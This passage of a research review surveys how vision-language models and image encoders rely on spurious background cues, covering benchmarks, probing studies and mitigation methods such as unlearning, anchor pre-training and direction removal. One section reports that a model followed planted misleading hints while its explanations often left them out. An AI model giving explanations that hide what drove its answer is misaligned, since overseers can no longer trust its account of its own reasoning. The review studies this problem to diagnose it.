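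| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions, which is less surprising than it sounds because each question has a wrong option that GPT-4o had already chosen. The synthetic pictures are a fairer test, but chance could still affect the results because of how the pictures were selected. With ten pictures of each kind, a model whose true accuracy was 50% both with and without the cue would still show a drop of 30 points or more about 13% of the time, and any of three models could have shown such a drop.

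Background context, such as a lake that makes a model describe a dry person as wet, is only one category of spurious pattern in SpuriVerse. In 37.1% of the patterns, the most conspicuous thing in the image draws attention away from the relevant one, and in 33.1% the cue is an object that often appears with the wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the patterns and tested them on patterns they had not seen.

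| Fine-tuning data | Unseen patterns, Llama 3.2 11B | Unseen patterns, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

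Training on the synthetic pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen patterns but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for their ordinary performance. The models may instead have learned to reject whatever answer the most obvious cue suggests. That answer was always wrong in the synthetic training pictures, but in ordinary photographs an umbrella is reasonable evidence of rain. The smaller drop with mixed data fits both explanations.

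### Remembered facts about familiar objects

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to pictures that contradict well-known facts. They added a fifth leg to mammals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and extra rows to game boards, then asked the models to count. They also used optical illusions and grids of shapes with one irregular cell.

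Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100% on unmodified pictures but averaged 17.05% on modified ones, where 75.70% of their responses matched the expected wrong answer. Their accuracy on animal legs was 2.12%. GPT-5, tested later in 2025, scored 30.72% overall, with 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on legs.

Removing the background raised the five models' average accuracy to 38.14%, and Vo and colleagues conclude that background cues trigger the errors. But "background" is broader here than in Waterbirds. For animals, the removal crops the picture to the lower half, which contains the legs, so it also removes most of the animal. A model that no longer recognises a puma may be less likely to answer "four", so the result does not show that the models relied on scenery.

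Removing the background reduced the rate of the expected wrong answer from 75.70% to 35.12%, but it also raised the rate of other wrong answers from about 7% to 27%.

Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered average accuracy by 4.49 points even though the scene was unchanged, which suggests that remembered facts influenced the answers. Context within a picture can also mislead a model when memory plays no part. The grids were new designs that no model could have memorised, yet accuracy on them was only 22.44%, and 43.45% of answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells.

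Newer models still make errors based on what an object usually looks like. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. In October 2026 they asked nine models released that year whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The table shows results for five of the models on the 452 edited photographs.

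| Model | Correctly answered "not visible" |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% |

All nine models answered at least 94% of the questions about the unedited photographs correctly, and human annotators recognised 98% of the missing parts. The scenery is the same in both photographs of each pair, so errors on the edited photographs are not evidence that the models rely on the background either. When a bicycle's handlebar is missing, the rest of the bicycle still suggests that it has one.

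### Evidence that the model encodes but does not use

A multimodal model can answer wrongly because its encoder did not capture the relevant information or because its language model did not use it, and the answer alone does not show which. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each happens, using questions about the colour, material and shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has a CLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose encoder was trained for the model.

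The first probe converted the object's visual tokens into a ranking of words at each layer of the language model. For a yellow car, "yellow" should rank above other colours. A logistic regression combined these rankings across layers to test whether the tokens contained the right attribute. A second probe checked whether the model had located the object. If both probes found evidence for the correct answer but the model still got it wrong, the error counted as encoded but unused.

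By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were failures to use information that the model had encoded. Because a probe can find evidence that is not there, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let m be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence, and n the share after adding noise to the object. Then

share encoded but unused ≥ 1 − m/n.

For example, if m were 15% and n were 60%, the share would be at least 75%. The bound assumes that the probes detect missing evidence at least as reliably when the evidence is truly absent as they do after noise is added. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

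An intervention supports the diagnosis. Increasing the language model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The intervention requires knowing where the object is, and it left most errors uncorrected.

The same problem appears in linear classifiers that misuse information in CLIP's embeddings. Other 2026 studies of multimodal models have similar findings. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that the evidence for the correct answer was readable in the middle layers of three models but had little effect on the output until the last layers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that when encoders registered changes to images, the models' answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases, although not every change to an image should change the answer.

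Probes can overstate what a model has encoded. Vo and colleagues found that a linear classifier on a small LLaVA model's SigLIP encoder could tell four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy, while the full model scored 49.71%. But they made the five-legged animals by editing pictures, and encoders preserve traces of image processing, which the classifier may have detected instead of the extra leg. Luo and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-VL-8B, whose internal state distinguished edited from original photographs better than its answers did. A probe worked just as well on a region far from the missing part, so it may have detected the editing instead of the absence.

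Locating the parts of an image that influence a model's answer is also difficult. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that the visual tokens that most affect the answer often lie outside the object in question. This could mean the model relies on context. But an encoder mixes information between patches, so a token from the background may also carry information about the object.

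Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, studied a different failure to use evidence by asking questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures showing several cars. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models gave a single answer in 95.8% to 100% of 457 such cases. The correct response was to list the possibilities or ask which car the user meant.

Asking the models to list the candidates first raised the share of correct responses to between 15% and 89%. Marking the candidates in the picture helped Gemini but hardly changed the other four. When Dai and colleagues added instructions to inspect the candidates, judge whether the question had a unique answer and then decide, all five reached 87% to 91%. However, these instructions also indicate what kind of response is wanted. A model that answers for the most prominent car may be guessing the user's intention,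 so the result is weak evidence about whether the models rely on backgrounds.

### Reasoning, zooming in and explanations

General instructions to reason step by step have had mixed effects. In the 2024 MM-SpuBench tests, prompts that named the type of cue and asked for reasoning raised Claude 3 Opus's accuracy from 77.2% to 81.7% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 58.1% to 47.9%. On SpuriVerse's original questions, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 25.0%, left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's at 37.9% and slightly lowered Llama 3.2 11B's.

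A specific warning worked better. When Yang and colleagues told the models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, accuracy rose to 41.9% for GPT-4o, 51.6% for Qwen and 50.0% for Llama. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2 points, so the warning avoided most of the loss caused by fine-tuning, but its gains were smaller.

Similar instructions helped much less with remembered facts. In Vo and colleagues' tests, telling models to rely only on the picture raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.70. As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. This correlation doesn't show that reasoning length affected accuracy, since harder questions may also prompt longer reasoning.

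Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools to crop and enlarge images, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. Cropping to the object often helps CLIP more clearly, because it removes misleading context. o4-mini used the tools on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy was higher when it spent longer using them. It may have used them so rarely because it was already confident in its answers, such as that a puma has four legs.

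Models often keep the expected answer even when given direct evidence against it. After the nine 2026 models gave their first answer, Luo and colleagues told them that an object detector had not found the part. The average share of correct answers rose from 50.6% to 66.1%, but 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model.

A model's explanation also doesn't reliably show whether it has resisted a cue. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) added hints that endorsed a wrong answer, either as marks on the image or as text. They compared responses to the same 50 pictures of coloured polygons, all of which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without hints.

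| Misleading hints | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Chose it without mentioning any hint |
|---|---|---|
| Image marks only | 88% | 80% |
| Image marks and text | 98% | 12% |

Adding the text made the model's explanations mention the hints more often, but the model was no less likely to follow them. When both hints were present, 35 of the 49 wrong answers came with explanations that mentioned only the text. Asking for visual evidence and an acknowledgement of any hints did not reliably reduce these errors either. It increased them in seven of 12 comparisons of models and tasks, reduced them in three and made no difference in two.

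A planted hint is more explicit than a natural background, such as a pond behind a duck, and the model may treat it as information from the user. The experiment therefore does not measure how often models use natural backgrounds without mentioning them. It does show that a developer cannot judge whether a model relies on a cue by whether the model mentions using it.

### Unlearning links between objects and backgrounds

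Developers can also train a multimodal model to stop inferring objects from their surroundings. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces PURGE, a method that sorts training pictures into a "retain" set and a "forget" set. In one version, the retain set contains pictures of the object without its usual context, such as a bird with no feeder, and the forget set contains pictures of the context without the object. Other versions mask part of each picture or sort pictures by the model's errors.

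The simplest training objective is to minimise

L = −E_retain[log P(correct answer)] + λ E_forget[log P(wrong answer)],

where λ sets the strength of forgetting. The first term rewards correct answers on the retain set, and the second makes the wrong answers on the forget set less likely. Because the second term can keep falling without limit and damage the model, two other objectives limit how far it moves from the original.

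In experiments on LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, PURGE reduced both reports of absent objects and errors linked to spurious cues, while overall performance held steady or improved in most tests. However, a model could learn to deny that an object is present whenever its usual context appears. The version of PURGE that sorts by context leaves out pictures containing both the bird and the feeder, so it does not directly train the model to keep recognising birds at feeders.

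PURGE trains the projector and small add-on layers in the language model but leaves the image encoder frozen. The encoder's output contains the same information about the background as before, so any improvement must come from how the rest of the model uses that output.

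## Training encoders to ignore the background

PURGE does not change the image encoder. Other methods change the encoder's weights or its output so that the background has less effect on the embedding. In principle, this helps every classifier built on the encoder, even one whose training data contain no counterexamples, but some users of a general-purpose encoder need information about the background.

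### Anchor pre-training

Zaazou and Thomas start from a finished encoder, CLIP or SigLIP 2, and retrain it on pasted pictures. They call the method Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training. For birds, they used about 5,000 cut-outs from CUB and scenes from 50 categories of Places365, leaving out every bird that appears in the Waterbirds validation or test sets. The method has four steps:

1. Paste one bird onto K random backgrounds. K was 10 in the main experiments.
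2. Compute the embeddings of these pictures with a frozen copy of the encoder, average them and scale the result to length 1. This is the bird's anchor, a.
3. Paste the same bird onto new random backgrounds and train the encoder to bring each picture's embedding f(x) close to the anchor, by minimising 1 − cos(f(x), a).
4. Freeze the retrained encoder and use it with a linear probe or class descriptions.

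Each bird has its own anchor, so the loss uses no class labels.

The averaging step builds on the finding that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. Before scaling, the anchor is then

a ≈ v_object + (1/K) Σₖ v_background,ₖ = v_object + μ + ε,

where μ is the average embedding of all backgrounds and ε is the chance deviation of these K backgrounds from that average. μ is not zero, because embeddings of natural images all point in roughly the same direction. But it is the same for every bird, because the backgrounds are random and have nothing to do with the species. It therefore cannot help a classifier tell waterbirds from landbirds.

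The noise ε shrinks as K, the number of backgrounds averaged, grows. If single backgrounds vary around μ with variance σ², the sum of K independent backgrounds has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides the variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. With ten backgrounds, the variance is a tenth as large and the typical deviation is about a third as large. Zaazou and Thomas confirmed this rate by comparing sample averages with the average of 100,000 scene photographs.

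Whatever the encoder computes, its average output over randomly chosen backgrounds depends only on the object, even if the embedding is not an exact sum. Additivity gives some assurance that this average still describes the object well. A single background per anchor still gave 87.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because the leftover background is unrelated to the class. Using 16 backgrounds per anchor raised this to 92.1%.

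### Results on Waterbirds

The table gives the worst-group accuracy of linear probes. The control used the same pasted pictures and the same compute, but trained the encoder to predict the class labels instead of the anchors.

| Encoder | Retraining | 95% correlation | 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Control | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Anchors | 92.1% | 91.8% |
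| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | None | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | Control | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | Anchors | 93.2% | 92.7% |

With anchors, the probe performs about equally well whether or not its training data contain counterexamples. However, most of the gain comes from training on birds against random backgrounds. For CLIP at 100% correlation, the control achieved 47 of the 67 points gained. How much the anchors add also depends on the original model. Across four CLIP models pre-trained on different web data, the control scored between 63.6% and 87.4%, while every model scored at least 91% with anchors.

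The 100% figures apply only to the probe's training data. The retraining images showed both kinds of bird on every kind of background, so they included plenty of counterexamples, though without labels. Waterbirds also consists of CUB birds pasted onto scenes, so the test closely resembles the retraining.

Zero-shot accuracy on the worst group improved less, from 51.3% to 72.1% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2. The text encoder did not change, so the class names describe the birds as poorly as before.

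Fine-tuning undoes the encoder's invariance to the background. When Zaazou and Thomas unfroze the encoder and trained it on Waterbirds images in which the background correlates with the type of bird, worst-group accuracy fell sharply. They recommend keeping the encoder frozen.

### Real photographs

CounterAnimal provides a harder test because its photographs are unedited. Zaazou and Thomas fitted probes to distinguish bramblings from bulbuls and ptarmigans from prairie chickens. In the training photographs, each species appeared on only one background, and the test photographs included each species on the other's background. Anchor pre-training raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points for both pairs. In zero-shot classification of bramblings and bulbuls, SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy rose from 36.3% to 56.7%.

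Zaazou and Thomas also replaced the anchors with two random vectors at right angles to each other, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Probes still scored 90.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds, so mapping images with different backgrounds to one point is enough to suppress the background there. On CounterAnimal, the anchors made a difference, because without them worst-group accuracy fell to 11.7% for bramblings and bulbuls and 7.1% for the other pair.

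The probes averaged 23.1% accuracy on one pair and 14.7% on the other, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they followed the background. All four species are landbirds, so the training had pushed their representations towards the same vector and erased much of what distinguishes them. Anchors from the original encoder preserve those differences.

For vehicles, Zaazou and Thomas retrained a different CLIP model on about 80,000 cut-outs from MS-COCO, leaving out trucks and motorbikes. They then fitted probes on NICO++ photographs in which every car stood on grass and every truck in water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP model. The encoder had therefore learned to ignore the surroundings of vehicles in general, including trucks, which it was not retrained on.

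### Generated backgrounds

Yadav and colleagues train on generated backgrounds instead of pasting objects onto existing scenes. An object detector and a segmentation model outline the object in each training photograph, and an image generator redraws the background four times, using a different prompt each time.

Yadav and colleagues train a ResNet-50 to match two variants of the same photograph, which show the same object on different backgrounds, and to tell them apart from variants of other photographs. The loss has the same form as CLIP's, with the second variant in place of the caption. Only the object helps the network match the variants, whereas ordinary image-only training matches two crops of one picture, so a shared background also helps. They then fine-tune the network on the labels with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group.

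The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of methods that use no generated images. The MetaShift test images show cats and dogs on shelves, and the NICO++ test images show foxes and wolves in autumn scenes and dim light. None of these settings appears in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
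| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds, contrastive training and group DRO | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

Only the MetaShift result is clearly better than last-layer retraining, which takes far less compute. An earlier method that recombines parts of the training images reached 78.3% on MetaShift.

On Waterbirds, training on the generated pictures without the contrastive stage gave 89.6%, so that stage adds about 3 points. Fine-tuning all layers at the same learning rate, instead of using a lower rate for the early layers, gave 85.8%. This agrees with Zaazou and Thomas's observation that fine-tuning can destroy the invariance.

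### Removing a direction from the embedding

If the background corresponds to a known direction in the embedding, a developer can subtract it without any training. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, proposed a method of this kind called RoboShot:

1. Ask a language model for spurious differences between the classes. For Waterbirds, the answers include "water background" and "land background".
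2. Embed the two phrases with the text encoder and take the difference, v.
3. Remove this direction from the image embedding x:

   x′ = x − [(x · v)/(v · v)] v.

4. Ask for the true differences, such as a long or short beak, and strengthen the corresponding direction in the same way, by adding instead of subtracting.
5. Compare the result with the class descriptions.

Adila and colleagues give an example that fits the earlier notation, in which b describes the bird and s the scene. A landbird on water has b = −0.3 and s = 0.7. The description "waterbird" has a value of 0.6 for the bird and 0.4 for the scene, because the text encoder associates the word with water. The score is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.10, so the model wrongly classifies the bird as a waterbird.

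Suppose the direction from the language model is slightly off, with −0.1 for the bird and 0.9 for the scene. Removing it leaves b = −0.22 and s = −0.02, and the score falls to −0.14, which gives the correct answer but also removes about a quarter of the information about the bird.

In zero-shot use, removing the component along v from the image embedding gives the same scores as removing it from every class description's embedding, because both subtract the same product from x · t. The removal step therefore corrects the classifier as much as the representation.

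The table shows results on Waterbirds for two CLIP models and two other image-text models, AltCLIP and ALIGN.

| Model | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 54.4% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 45.2% | 88.7% | 79.9% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 54.8% | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.0% | 72.0% | 50.9% |

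Worst-group accuracy improved for three of the four models, but average accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points for three of them. Worst-group accuracy also depended on the source of the phrases. For ViT-B/32, it was 54.4% with phrases from ChatGPT and 32.4% with phrases from the weaker Flan-T5.

One reason for the losses is that a single direction rarely contains only the unwanted feature. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *SEM*, measured this with professions and gender or race. They fitted a linear classifier to predict profession from CLIP embeddings, using data in which the professions were balanced across groups. A second classifier then tried to predict gender or race from the first one's scores alone. Their measure is

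D = 1 − (accuracy from profession scores − chance) / (accuracy from the embedding − chance).

A D of 1 means the profession scores contain no information about gender or race, and a D of 0 means they contain as much as the embedding does. For CLIP embeddings, D was as low as 0.05 to 0.15. After a sparse autoencoder split the embeddings into many components, D was about twice as high for gender and more than five times as high for race. Backgrounds may be easier to separate from objects than gender is from professions, so these results are only indirect evidence about Waterbirds.

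*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, a method that removes the sparse autoencoder components that best match a description of the spurious feature. DIAL does this only for images whose embeddings look unusual for their predicted class. In Zaazou and Thomas's zero-shot tests of CLIP on Waterbirds, DIAL reached 59.7% accuracy on the worst group, slightly above RoboShot's 58.0%.

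*PRISM* (2025) trains a projection using scene descriptions written by a language model. With a CLIP ResNet-50, it reached 70.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 62.0% for a version that only projects out the background direction.

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, DAT, with RoboShot and several related methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Orth-Cali removes the spurious direction from the class descriptions, and TIE shifts each image embedding along that direction. The starred versions use CLIP to estimate the backgrounds instead of using labels.

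| Method | Information about the background | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | 41.4% | 31.9% |
| RoboShot | A language model's answers | 54.4% | 45.2% |
| Orth-Cali | Descriptions of the backgrounds | 55.0% | 58.9% |
| TIE* | Descriptions of the backgrounds | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| TIE | Descriptions and a background label for each test image | 71.4% | 78.8% |
| DAT* | Descriptions and reference images with class labels | 64.0% | 79.8% |
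| DAT | Descriptions and reference images from each group | 75.1% | 83.3% |

DAT lowers an image's similarity to a group's description if the image is far from that group's reference images, relative to how spread out those images are. It used 56 reference images per group, and the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. If bird type and background were perfectly correlated, there would be no such images to use. Better information about the background generally brings higher accuracy in this comparison, and TIE loses 17 points on ViT-L/14 when it has to estimate the backgrounds.

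### The cost in generality

Zaazou and Thomas tested how anchor pre-training affects CLIP's zero-shot recognition of 24 kinds of scene from Places365, using pictures without birds. The unweighted average of their published accuracies falls from 89% to 27% after anchor pre-training. The table shows six of the scenes and the two bird classes.

| Class | Original CLIP | After anchor pre-training |
|---|---|---|
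| Classroom | 93% | 0% |
| Ocean | 81% | 1% |
| Rainforest | 79% | 5% |
| Pond | 90% | 41% |
| Windmill | 97% | 70% |
| Igloo | 93% | 81% |
| Landbird | 76% | 94% |
| Waterbird | 68% | 75% |

Retraining may have harmed recognition of windmills and igloos less because they are objects as well as scenes. All 24 kinds of scene had served as backgrounds during retraining, so the encoder had learned to treat them as noise. Recognition of scenes not used in retraining might decline less.

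The test also does not show whether the information is gone or has only moved away from the matching text embeddings. A linear probe for scenes would help answer this, but Zaazou and Thomas did not report one. They did measure how far the average embedding of a class of birds moved when the background changed from land to water, relative to the spread of the embeddings. This figure fell from 30.4 to 2.2 for CLIP, compared with 9.8 for the control, so when a bird is present, the embedding carries much less information about the scene.

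The experiments did not test retrieval or captioning, where similar drops in performance are likely. If a duck on a pond and a duck on a lawn have nearly the same embedding, a search for "a duck on a pond" can't reliably separate them. The effect on captions is harder to predict, because many multimodal language models use the embeddings of individual patches, while the anchor loss acts on the embedding of the whole image.

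Yadav and colleagues don't report testing scene recognition, retrieval or captioning either. This matters less than for an encoder that developers share between tasks, because their network is fine-tuned for a single task.

Direction removal is easier to reverse, because a developer can keep the original embeddings and subtract the direction only for the task that needs it. It can still reduce accuracy on that task, as in the lower average accuracies with RoboShot. Yalavarthi et al. and Guimard et al. report less biased image retrieval with their methods, but less biased results do not mean that searches for scenery still work.

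*Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the text prompt rather than the image embedding. For each test image, it adjusts the prompt until the model assigns every class about the same probability from the background alone, then classifies the full image with that prompt. The paper reports a gain of more than 25 points on the worst group of Waterbirds. The encoder can still be used for other tasks, but the prompt has to be optimised separately for every image.

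### Specifying what is spurious

Anchor pre-training needs outlines of the objects, though not many or very accurate ones. On Waterbirds with a 100% correlation between bird type and background, CLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% with exact outlines, 89.9% with outlines that included a margin of background, and 82.5% with plain rectangles. Fifty cut-out birds worked nearly as well as 5,000 if each appeared on at least 16 backgrounds.

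An outline of an object can only separate it from cues that lie outside it. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that their method would not work on CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the person. They also suggest using it to remove scanner artefacts from medical images, but did not test this. A stain or scanner affects the tumour as well as the tissue around it, so pasting the tumour onto new backgrounds would leave traces of the stain or scanner in the tumour. The adversarial layer for camera traces avoids this problem because it uses labels for the file settings.

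Yadav and colleagues' method needs more information than RoboShot. Its detector uses the class name to find the object, a person writes the prompts for the new backgrounds, and group DRO requires a background label for every training image. RoboShot needs only the class names, but it relies on a language model to name the spurious cue and a text encoder to represent it. This could plausibly work for water, but is much less likely to work for a hospital's tissue stain.

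A different pre-training objective might reduce the problem without any such information. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trains on images and captions without pushing mismatched pairs apart, and reports less sensitivity to the background than the methods it was compared with. On ImageNet-9, the accuracy of a linear probe on its embeddings still fell from 91.0% when the background was replaced with one from the same class to 79.8% when the replacement came from a random class.

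DIAL+, a version of DIAL, finds spurious features automatically. It switches off each component of an embedding separately to see whether the predicted class changes, then removes the components that change it most often in images with unusual embeddings. On CelebA, this worked about as well as naming the feature, and both versions reached 85.2% accuracy on the worst group with ViT-L/14. But a component that changes the prediction is not necessarily misleading, since context such as the flame of a burning match can also help the model predict correctly.
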